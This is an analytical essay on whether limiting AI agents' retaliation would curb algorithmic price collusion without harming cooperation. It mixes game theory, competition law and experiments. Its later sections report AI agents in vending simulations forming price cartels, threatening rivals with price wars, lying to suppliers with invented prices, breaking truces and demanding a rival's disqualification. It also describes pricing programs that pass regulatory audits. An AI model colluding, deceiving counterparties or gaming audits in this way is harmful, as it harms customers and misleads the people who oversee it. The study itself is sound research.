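European law already recognizes that a threat of ordinary competition can hold prices up. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), on abuses by dominant firms, cover firms that are dominant together because they coordinate tacitly. To show that such firms have a reason to keep coordinating, the Commission needs only a credible deterrent, which may be the prospect of a return to normal competition. It doesn't have to prove that anyone threatened or retaliated.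 But the Commission uses this to decide whether the firms are dominant, which is not itself unlawful. Under the same guidelines, a price above average total cost can never be predatory. So firms can generally carry out the threat lawfully, even though it can be used as evidence that they are dominant together.

A ban on added punishment would still have some effect, because harsher punishments allow less patient sellers to collude. Suppose the sellers respond to any cut by both charging 2 for one round and then going back to 6. Each earns 20 in that round instead of 36, so a cheat gains 4.5 now and loses 16 a round later. Cheating does not pay if

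4.5 ≤ 16δ, which means δ ≥ 0.28.

The sellers must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A seller whose rival charges 2 could earn 4.5 more that round by charging 3.5, but it would then face another round at 2, so the same δ of 0.28 is enough. This plan would be lawful under a below-cost test, since the sellers have no costs, but a ban on added punishment would rule it out. The sellers would then have to rely on withdrawal, which needs a δ of 0.53.

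The ban would therefore break up cartels whose members have a δ between 0.28 and 0.53. Pricing software is unlikely to fall in that range, because frequent price changes put its δ very close to 1. Learned punishments may also be too mild to break the rule. The Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied punished so mildly that they would probably have passed a test for lost profit.

### Limiting how long or how hard an agent may respond

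A more modest rule would allow retaliation but cap it, in the hope that a short or mild response is enough to protect useful cooperation but too weak to hold a cartel together. Comparing how patient agents must be to sustain each of the two shows whether this could work.

Take a limit of three rounds. After a defection, both players stop cooperating for three rounds and then start again. In the dilemma, a defector gains 1 and then loses 1 in each of the three rounds, so defecting does not pay if

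1 ≤ δ + δ² + δ³, which means δ ≥ 0.54.

In the seller game the cheat gains 4.5, then loses 4 in each of the three rounds when both charge 4. Cheating does not pay if

4.5 ≤ 4(δ + δ² + δ³), which means δ ≥ 0.58.

| How long both sides withdraw | δ needed in the dilemma | δ needed to hold a price of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One round | not enough at any δ below 1 | not enough at any δ below 1 |
| Two rounds | 0.62 | 0.67 |
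| Three rounds | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| For ever | 0.50 | 0.53 |

A shorter limit raises both figures. A limit of two or three rounds would only separate players whose patience falls in a gap of about 0.05. Both games are easy for players as patient as pricing software.

Limiting retaliation to one round harms cooperation in the dilemma more than it harms the cartel. The players in the dilemma lose cooperation entirely, while the sellers can no longer sustain a price of 6 but can settle for a slightly lower one. If δ is 0.9, a single round at a price of 4 is enough to stop them cheating on a price of 5.77, because the best undercut gains about 3.52 and the lost round costs about 3.55 after discounting.

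Both pairs can also get around the one-round limit if the cheater makes amends. Tit-for-tat deters a single defection in the dilemma this way at a δ of 0.50. The defector goes back to cooperating at once and lets the other player defect against it for one round, so it loses 2 points instead of 1.

Sellers can do the same. After any cut, the cheat returns to 6 while its rival charges 4.5 for one round, and then both charge 6 again. The cheat earns 27 in that round instead of 36. It could earn 7.03 more by charging 4.125, but that would bring another round of punishment and cost it 9 in the next round. Accepting the punishment is at least as profitable if δ is at least 7.03/9, or about 0.78. This requires more patience than the dilemma does, but no more than pricing software would have. The punisher gives up no profit in that round, because 4.5 is its best response to a price of 6. This arrangement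 satisfies both a one-round limit and a ban on added punishment, yet it still sustains the cartel price.

The cap could instead limit severity, by allowing a seller to match a rival's cut but not go below it. Lu and Wright (2010), in *Tacit collusion with price-matching punishments*, analysed sellers who match the lowest price anyone charged in the previous round. They found that matching can sustain collusion under some conditions, though always at a price below the monopoly price, which corresponds to the cartel price here. In the seller game, the highest price that matching can sustain is 12/(3 − δ), which is about 5.7 when δ is 0.9, as given earlier, and 5.97 when δ is 0.99. If sellers are patient, a rule against going below a rival's price would spare customers almost none of the overcharge.

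### Banning withdrawal as well

The remaining option is to forbid withdrawal too. In the dilemma, a player would then have to keep cooperating with a partner who defects. Whether such a player can avoid exploitation is a separate problem.

In pricing, such a ban would forbid much of ordinary competition. A seller with no interest in punishing anyone still lowers its price when its rival does, because that loses it the least profit. In the seller game, it lowers its price by a quarter of the rival's cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) consider allowing only pricing programs that ignore competitors' prices and their consequences. Such programs could not threaten anyone, but the researchers call the restriction "far too limiting" because it leaves no room to react to market conditions.

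An exception for matching a rival's price would let ordinary competitors respond, but matching can also hold a cartel together. Courts have not fully settled how to treat matching even in predation cases. The trial judge in the American Airlines case thought American had a defence because it had matched the newcomers' fares without undercutting them. The Tenth Circuit declined to rule on whether that defence exists.

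The ban could also leave customers worse off than ordinary competition would. Suppose both sellers charge 6 and neither may lower its price in response to the other. One of them independently cuts its price to 4.5, the most profitable cut it can make. The rival must stay at 6, so the first seller has no reason to go lower. Customers pay 4.5 or 6, whereas ordinary competition would have brought both prices down to 4.

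## Is an agent that cannot punish bound to be exploited?

Axelrod's tournaments made famous an objection to limits on retaliation. An agent that cannot respond to a defection gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate, so the partner will take what the agent offers and return nothing.

A law would make this worse, because laws are public. A partner who doesn't know how an agent will respond to a defection has some reason to be careful. Once everyone knows that agents must keep cooperating whatever happens, a partner does best by defecting every round, which earns 3 points instead of 2. Firms that obeyed the law would lose money to firms that ignored it, and would soon stop using agents wherever a partner could exploit them.

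The argument that an agent that cannot punish is bound to be exploited succeeds if the agent is forbidden even to stop cooperating. If the agent may stop cooperating and is forbidden only to punish beyond that, the argument mostly fails between two parties but is stronger in groups.

### With one partner, stopping is enough

Tit-for-tat only ever withdraws. Against a constant defector it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so it loses a single point compared with defecting from the start. At a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

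| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | 0 |
| Always defect | 12 | 10 |

Suppose an agent meets many partners, some of whom play tit-for-tat while the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection unless more than eight in nine partners are defectors. An agent that always cooperates earns less than a constant defector once more than four in nine partners are defectors. Even this overstates how well the unconditional cooperator does, because it assumes that partners don't change their behaviour after noticing that the agent always cooperates.

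Adding punishment would not make tit-for-tat any safer here. A player who defects in this game gets at least 1 whatever its partner does, so withdrawing cooperation already secures everything it could have had by not cooperating. Punishment might win cooperation from partners too impatient to be deterred by withdrawal alone. An agent that cannot punish misses those deals, but it is not exploited, because it still gets 1 a round.

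The first-round loss recurs with each new partner. A defector who can leave after one round and come back under another name could take a point from every tit-for-tat agent in turn. Punishment doesn't help, because the defector leaves before anyone can punish it, but a system for tracking reputations might.

An agent can even afford to withdraw less than tit-for-tat does. Suppose it always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. A partner who defects saves 1 point now and lowers the chance of receiving 2 points in the next round by 1 − q. Defecting does not pay if

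1 ≤ 2δ(1 − q).

At a δ of 0.9, q can be as high as 0.44. This leniency is useful because a single mistake can make two tit-for-tat players trade defections indefinitely, but it also lets a committed defector exploit the agent a little in every round. With q at 0.4, the agent gets 0.6 a round from such a partner instead of 1.

### Extortion

A partner who cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other side is harder to deal with than one who always defects. The computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described such partners in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). They proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate,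 meaning that the player's gain over the score for mutual defection is always a chosen multiple of the partner's gain.

The dilemma used here has a simple example. The extortioner never cooperates after its partner defects, and cooperates two times out of three after its partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 2y/3 of them. Each act of cooperation costs the player 1 and gives the other 2, so the average scores are

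partner: 1 − y + 2(2y/3) = 1 + y/3

extortioner: 1 − 2y/3 + 2y = 1 + 4y/3.

The extortioner's score always exceeds 1 by four times as much as its partner's does. The partner scores highest by cooperating every time, which gives it 1.33 and the extortioner 2.33. Fair cooperation would have given them 2 each.

The partner has accepted a bad deal, but it isn't exploited under the definition used here, because 1.33 is more than the 1 it could secure by defecting. Press and Dyson compared the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. A partner that adjusts its behaviour step by step towards whatever scores best, the "evolutionary opponent" of their title, will end up accepting. Pricing and bidding programs that learn by trial and error might well behave like this. Press and Dyson also proved that remembering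 more of the past does not, by itself, get the partner a better deal.

An extortioner's partner can protect itself by refusing the bargain, which only requires withdrawing cooperation. When tit-for-tat meets this extortioner, each answers the other's defections with its own, and before long both defect for good and get 1 each. Compared with accepting the bargain, the tit-for-tat player loses 0.33 a round and the extortioner loses 1.33. An extortioner that noticed this would do better to play fair and get 2. The protection depends on the extortioner noticing and on the agent accepting a small loss.

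People seem willing to take that loss. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against extortionate or generous programs without being told which. The extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but the generous programs earned more overall because people cooperated with them more. Extortionate programs also do badly against each other, since both soon defect permanently.

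A rule against withdrawal would remove this protection. An agent that had to keep cooperating would get 1.33 from this extortioner and even less from a greedier one.

### In a group, withdrawal hits the wrong people

In a pair, withdrawing cooperation can hurt only one other member, the defector. Larger groups often share a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they contributed, so a member who stops contributing hurts all the others equally.

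Economists study this with the public goods game. Suppose that three players, A, B and C, each have 10 units and can put any number of them into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. Each unit contributed returns 0.5 to every player, including the one who gave it, so contributing always costs the contributor 0.5 on balance. C decides to contribute nothing:

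| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three contribute | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A and B contribute, C does not | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A then withdraws, B still contributes | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Nobody contributes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B contribute and each pays 1 to take 3 from C | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| A and B contribute and share the pool without C | 15 | 15 | 10 |

When A withdraws, C loses 5, but so does B, who did nothing wrong and now has half of what it started with. B will probably withdraw too, and the group is back where it began.

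In theory, the threat of withdrawal can still sustain cooperation in a group. If all three play the grim trigger, C gains 5 once by free-riding and loses 5 in every later round, so a δ of 0.50 is enough, as it was for two players. But one player who free-rides by mistake, or who will never contribute, then ends cooperation for everyone.

Targeted punishment avoids this. If A and B each pay 1 to take 3 from C, free-riding leaves C with 14, less than the 15 it would get by contributing. The deterrent acts within the round, so it works even if C doesn't care about the future, and A and B can keep contributing. But because punishing costs the punisher, A and B would each rather leave it to the other, which gives the group a second social dilemma on top of the first.

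Where exclusion is possible, it sacrifices less. If A and B keep C out, they get 15 each, as much as when everyone contributed. Exclusion withdraws cooperation from one person only. A group can lock a free-rider out of a shared database, but not out of cleaner air. Contracts, mediators and reputation can also help protect against free-riding.

A ban on added punishment therefore does the most harm in groups that share something they cannot stop free-riders from using. The amount of harm depends on whether members would have punished free-riders at all, and whether they would have punished the right members. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments with people.

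### What people do with the power to punish

The best-known of these experiments is in Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). People in groups of four each got 20 tokens a round, and every member received 0.4 tokens for each token anyone in the group contributed. They played ten rounds in which they could pay to reduce one another's income and ten in which they could not. When the groups changed every round, people contributed about 19% of their tokens without punishment and 58% with it. When the groups stayed together, they contributed about 38% without punishment and 85% with it.

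Some of that punishment might have been an investment, since a free-rider who reforms contributes more to the punisher's own group. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter removed this motive by ensuring that 240 students never met the same person twice, so punishers could not gain from a free-rider's later improvement. Students could pay 1 unit to reduce another member's earnings by 3, and 84% did so at least once. In about three-quarters of cases, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was allowed and declined when it was not.

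These results support the objection for groups. Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero even though most people began by contributing. Members reversed the decline when they could punish.

Punishment looks much worse in games between two people. In *Winners Don't Punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. Some could only cooperate or defect. Others could also pay 1 to make their partner lose 4. This option raised cooperation from about 21% to 52% in one version of the game and from 43% to 60% in another, but it did not raise average earnings, because the losses from punishment cancelled out the gains from cooperation. The people who punished most tended to earn least. The highest earners responded to defection by defecting, as tit-for-tat does, and did not pay to punish.

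Punishers may also choose the wrong targets. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the four-person public goods game with 1,120 participants in sixteen cities. In some cities, people often punished group members who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishments. The power to punish helped some groups much more than others, and average contributions when it was available ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston.

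Whether punishment leaves a group better off also depends on how long the group lasts. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared groups of three that played for 10 rounds with groups that played for 50. In the longer games, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not, because the threat kept contributions high and members rarely had to carry it out. AI agents that deal with each other thousands of times would be more like the groups in the longer games, if they punish as those people did.

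### Language models mostly reward

Early tests suggest that they don't. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could sanction one another or one without sanctions. Each agent had 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep, and each group shared 1.6 times what its members contributed. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend 1 token to give another member 1 or to take 3 away. If everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributed, each would earn 40.

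The design follows a 2006 experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues, which provides a human benchmark. In the last six rows of the table, every model except GPT-4o-mini is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
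|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | close to none (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | none | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | none | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | none | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | none | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
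| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | none | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. The Llama agents contributed as much as people did and gave about seventeen rewards for each punishment. The o1-mini agents mostly avoided the group with sanctions and free-rode in the group without them. One explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

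The Llama agents appear to have cooperated without punishment, but they never met a free-rider, because every member of the group ran on the same model and was inclined to contribute. The experiment doesn't show how a Llama agent would fare among o1-mini agents, which is the case the objection is about. In a group of seven, contributors can still come out ahead with two free-riders. If five members contribute everything, each gets back about 22.9 tokens from the pool for the 20 it put in. With only four contributors, each gets back about 18.3, less than it put in.

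Even a little punishment seems to have reduced earnings substantially. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. At their level of contributions, the Llama agents should have earned about 51.2 tokens a round, but they earned 46.8, so punishments apparently used up more than a third of their gains from cooperating. The GPT-4o agents contributed five tokens fewer, hardly ever punished, and earned more. At high effort, the o3-mini agents punished so much that they earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, though that result comes from a single run.

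Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models prefer rewards because they don't understand deterrence. The preference might equally be good judgement in a group with nobody to deter. The ratio of punishments to rewards can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't include whether the punished agents were free-riders. All of these models are also well behind current ones.

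### What happened when Anthropic dropped the training

Developers can change how an agent handles opponents by changing its training, and a series of Claude models provides a rough natural experiment. The results come mainly from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year, buying stock from suppliers it has to find and bargain with by email. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can write to one another.

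Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.7 lied and formed price cartels in these simulations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, gives a likely cause. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and found that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8.

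Opus 4.8 was much easier to cheat than Opus 4.7. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice what Opus 4.7 had paid. At the highest reasoning effort, it finished the year with $2,992 on average, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to scams and poor negotiation.

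Some of the decline had other causes. At a lower effort setting, Opus 4.8 made $5,787, nearly twice as much. Andon Labs suspects that the longer reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its notes more often and lost more information. The model also often left its machine mostly empty and would not lower its prices when sales stopped.

Anthropic and Andon Labs describe the effect on cartels differently. Anthropic wrote that Andon Labs "did not find clear instances of the kind of concerning in-game behaviors" covered in earlier system cards, which could suggest that the cartels had disappeared. Andon Labs wrote on the same day that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run, the model agreed to coordinate and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Andon Labs' account is the better guide because it is more specific and quotes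 the model's own messages.

Those messages are also evidence against the simplest explanation, that Opus 4.8 lost money because it could no longer punish. The model that lost thirty times as much to scams often threatened rivals with a price war if they left an agreed price, and it used these threats to hold a cartel together. In one message it warned that a competitor "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". Punishing a fraudulent wholesaler would not have recovered its money either, so it needed to recognize the fraud before paying.

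In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also wrote to other agents about six times as often as Opus 4.8, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as large.

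Forming more cartels did not make Fable 5 more successful. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals. GPT-5.5 rejected them all, which is not the same as being exploited. Both models finished ahead of Fable 5.

### Broken agreements

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) later reported that it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It was not loyal to them, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) lists broken truces and invented supplier bids among its tactics. Its rivals in one set of games were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese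 model, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

An agent may need little to protect itself, as one episode from those games shows. All three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

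Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, told Sol it would not report the matter, and lowered its own price to $2.14. This response was only withdrawal, and it came after about a day of lost sales, much like the first round that tit-for-tat loses.

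Sol, which had cheated first, then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. The management never intervened in these disputes. If it had acted on such complaints, Sol would have had its own victim punished, much as some people in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment punished members who had contributed more than they did.

Opus 5's matching price cut also broke the agreement to charge $2.15. An agent can therefore break an agreement in response to betrayal, and the reports of broken truces alone do not show that Opus 5 cheated first or that it punished anyone.

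The sequence from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 suggests that training an agent to defend its interests against opponents can also make it more willing to collude, but it doesn't establish that punishment is the link. The training that Anthropic dropped combined bargaining, general business sense and resistance to manipulation, and the later models differ from Opus 4.8 in many other ways. A cleaner test would remove only the willingness to retaliate from one model and check whether suppliers and rivals then exploited it.

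Results from more recent models suggest that an agent can have one of these two traits without the other. In September 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never taken part. It still bargained hard with suppliers. In one run it gave a new supplier a list of invented prices, claiming that its current supplier charged them, and the new supplier matched them. This was dishonest but not retaliatory, and it got Opus 5.5 better terms without a cartel.

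When each ran a machine alone, Opus 5.5 earned $9,235 and Opus 5 earned $11,182. Giving up cartels can't explain the difference, because a model running alone has no rivals to collude with. GPT-6 Sol, which did not collude either, made $14,428 alone and won three of its four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

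## Would a rule against retaliatory pricing stop collusion?

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) argues that pricing programs that learn to collude without human help do not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. He proposes a way to make such collusion unlawful. Like Calvano and colleagues, he counts high prices as collusion only when reward and punishment sustain them. The obvious remedy is to ban programs that reward and punish in this way.

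A price cut alone does not show whether a pricing program is punishing a rival or competing. A workable rule has to control something easier to check. It could limit the information a pricing program receives about its rivals or how often the program may change its price, or it could require evidence from the program's own records that it has been competing.

### Hiding the rival's price

Lamba and Zhuk (2022) make the best argument for keeping rivals' prices out of pricing software in *Pricing with algorithms*. In their model, an algorithm lists the seller's price for every price the rival might charge. It responds almost instantly, but the seller can replace it only occasionally.

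Suppose the two sellers in the game can charge only 4, the competitive price, or 6, the cartel price, and seller A's algorithm always charges 4. Seller B loses nothing by installing an algorithm that copies A, since both still charge 4. When A can next change its algorithm, it knows that B will match any price almost at once, so A is choosing a price for both of them. Charging 6 earns A 36 a round instead of 32. Lamba and Zhuk prove that with two prices and ordinary demand curves like the one in this game, the sellers always end up at the cartel price. With more prices, both sellers still earn more than they would by competing.

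Hiding A's price from B's software may not stop this process, because B can often work out the price from its own sales. In the seller game, a seller charging 6 sells 12 − 12 + p₂ units, so its sales equal its rival's price. If its sales drop from 6 to 4.5, the rival must have cut its price to 4.5. Real sales vary for many other reasons, so a seller would take longer to notice a price cut and would sometimes mistake another change in sales for one. This slows retaliation but doesn't prevent it. In the experiment by Bichler and colleagues described earlier, hiding the rival's price removed only about half of the overcharge.

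Lawmakers could also bar the software from seeing the seller's own sales, but then it could not learn what customers will pay. A ban limited to competitors' non-public data would do less. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in the US Congress in February 2024, focuses on algorithms that use such data, as Cho and Williams note in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024). Retail prices are usually public, so a seller could obey such a law and still match every price cut its competitors make.

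Judges have doubted that any order of this kind could work. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer wondered how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The order is a little more realistic for software, because a programmer can remove competitors' prices from the program's inputs, while a human manager can't forget them at will.

### Freezing prices

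MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market without collusion. They therefore favour regulating prices more directly, with rules on when and how firms set them. One such rule would make sellers hold each price for a fixed time, so that a seller who undercuts its rivals can keep the extra customers until they are able to respond.

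*Stopping Above-Cost Predatory Pricing* (Edlin, 2002) proposed a price freeze for a different purpose. If a newcomer enters a monopolist's market at a much lower price, the monopolist may not respond with a large price cut for a year or so. This protects the newcomer from a price war and gives the monopolist a reason to charge less before anyone enters. Stopping collusion between two established sellers is a different problem because it requires giving each a reason to undercut the other.

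In the seller game, a freeze would have to last more than twelve years to create that temptation, if a firm values profit a year away at 0.95 times profit now. The grim trigger works as before, except that each round lasts as long as the freeze. A seller therefore stays loyal if it values profit earned after the freeze at least 0.53 times as much as profit earned now.

That figure assumes the two sellers will face each other indefinitely. If there is also a one-in-three chance each year that something ends their rivalry, such as a takeover or a new product, a freeze of about seventeen months is enough to break up a cartel at 6. The sellers could still sustain a smaller overcharge. A freeze of a day or a week makes almost no difference under either assumption.

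Western Australia has a short price freeze for petrol. Stations must submit the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours, and the state publishes the prices. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied fifteen years of station prices in Perth, the state capital. Over about three years, the leading firms used price leadership and experiments to teach one another a common pricing pattern, and their margins rose. The daily freeze did not prevent this, and publishing every price may have made the pattern easier to learn. The study can't show what would have happened without the rule.

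Freezes can also raise prices without retaliation. Suppose seller 1 has to fix its price first, and seller 2 then chooses its best response, 3 + p₁/4. Seller 1 earns p₁ × (15 − 1.75p₁), which is highest when p₁ is about 4.29. Seller 2 responds with 4.07.

| | Seller 1 (moves first) | Seller 2 (responds) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4.29 | 4.07 |
| Profit per round | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| Profit if both charge 4 | 32 | 32 |

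Both sellers earn more than they would by competing, and customers lose about 2.8 a round. Seller 1 keeps its price up because it knows that seller 2 will follow part of the way, and neither has threatened the other. Economists call this leader-and-follower pattern a Stackelberg outcome. A staggered price freeze makes it more likely, and requiring all sellers to set their prices at the same moment avoids it.

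### Auditing a seller's regret

Harrington discusses how a regulator could try to detect retaliation directly, by reading a program's code or testing its responses in a simulated market. But the code of a large neural network shows little about how it will behave, and nobody can test every market it might face. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, also worry that sellers could cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions. They would instead require a seller to prove, from records of its actual prices and sales, that it has been competing.

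Their test uses calibrated regret, which is another name for the swap regret introduced earlier. Take every round in which a seller charged a certain price, and ask how much more it would have earned in those rounds by charging some other price, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Do this for each price the seller used, choosing the best replacement every time. In symbols, after T rounds,

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(pₜ)) − u(pₜ)],

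where pₜ is the price in round t, u is the profit it would bring in that round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. A seller passes if R is close to zero, which means that its prices were close to best responses.

The cartel in the seller game fails this test even if no seller cuts its price. At a price of 6, each seller's regret is the 4.5 a round it could have gained by undercutting. If both charge another price p, each seller's regret is 1.125 × (p − 4)².

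| Price both charge | Regret per round | Regret as a share of profit | Customers' loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.8% | 7.75 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 3.2% | 15 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 12.5% | 28 |

Regret grows with the square of the overcharge, so tolerating even a little regret is expensive for customers. Sellers who charge 4.5 have a sixteenth of the cartel's regret but cost customers more than a quarter as much as the cartel does. A regulator that ignores regret below 1% of profit would allow that price.

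The same audit would fail every cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, where each round of cooperation has a regret of 1. That is half of the 2 points a player earns from mutual cooperation, whereas the cartel's regret is an eighth of its profit. If regulators applied one percentage limit to everything agents do, a limit low enough to catch the cartel would also catch useful cooperation, so the audit has to be confined to markets.

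No adjustment to the formula would remove this problem, because the audit holds everyone else's conduct fixed, and reciprocity works by changing that conduct. Another measure, policy regret, does account for how others would later react. But Hartline and colleagues regard programs that minimise policy regret as a problem for pricing, because such programs can reach collusive outcomes.

### What the auditor needs to know

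Nobody can observe what a seller would have sold at a price it did not charge. The 2024 audit gets around this by having the seller choose its prices partly at random. In each round, the seller records the probability it gave each price, the price it drew, and how much it sold.

Suppose a seller charges 4.5 in 2% of rounds, chosen at random, and sells 9 units each time. The auditor divides 9 by 0.02 and enters 450 for each of those rounds and 0 for the others. The average is 9 units a round, which is what the seller would have sold by charging 4.5 throughout. The auditor can then compare the profit from 4.5 with the profit from the seller's usual price. This comparison doesn't require the program's code, its rivals' prices, or a theory of how customers choose.

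The auditor needs an estimate of the seller's costs, because a price that looks high may be competitive for a firm with high costs. If the auditor knows only a range, it uses the cost in that range that makes the seller's regret smallest. It then adds a margin of error to that regret, and the seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target level of regret. A seller that has experimented too little has a large margin of error and fails, even if it was competing.

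Each seller can pass or fail the test on its own records. This matters for fairness, because a firm can comply whatever its rivals do, and programs that keep calibrated regret low already exist. Sellers can also still respond to the same news. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because demand is higher, which is not collusion.

A simpler measure compares the seller's profit with what it could have earned from one fixed price. Hartline and colleagues show that this measure can miss collusion. In their example, competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. One of them can recognize buyers who would pay at most 0.5 for either product. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, because charging everyone the same would lose the benefit of telling buyers apart. Calibrated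 regret detects the collusion, because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices, charges each at least 1% of the time, and wants a margin of error of 5% of the highest price with 95% confidence. The formula in the 2024 paper then requires about 6.8 billion rounds, which would take over 200 years for a seller that changed its price every second. If the seller chose half of its prices at random, it would need about 290 million rounds, or nine years. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and a practical test might need far less data, but at present only very busy online markets come anywhere near that many rounds.

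*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement that sellers try every price. For prices a seller never charged, the auditor assumes the largest sales that the records allow. Suppose a seller charges 4 against a rival who also charges 4, sells 8 units for a profit of 32, and never tries 4.5. At 4.5 it would have sold 7 units and earned 31.5. But the auditor knows only that higher prices don't increase sales, so it has to allow for 8 units and a profit of 36, which gives the seller a regret of 4. The seller can clear itself by trying 4.5 occasionally. If its records show that it sells almost nothing at 7.9, it never needs to try 8 or 9.

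The 2025 paper also found that some Q-learning programs could overcharge and still pass the audit by settling on prices that would have been competitive for a firm with higher costs. They passed when the auditor allowed a wide range of possible costs, but failed when it knew the true cost fairly precisely. In the seller game, a firm whose units cost c to make would charge 4 + 2c/3 under ordinary competition, so two sellers with no costs who charge 6 look exactly like honest competitors with a cost of 3. If the auditor can't rule out a cost of 1, they can charge 4.67 instead of the competitive price of 4 and still pass.

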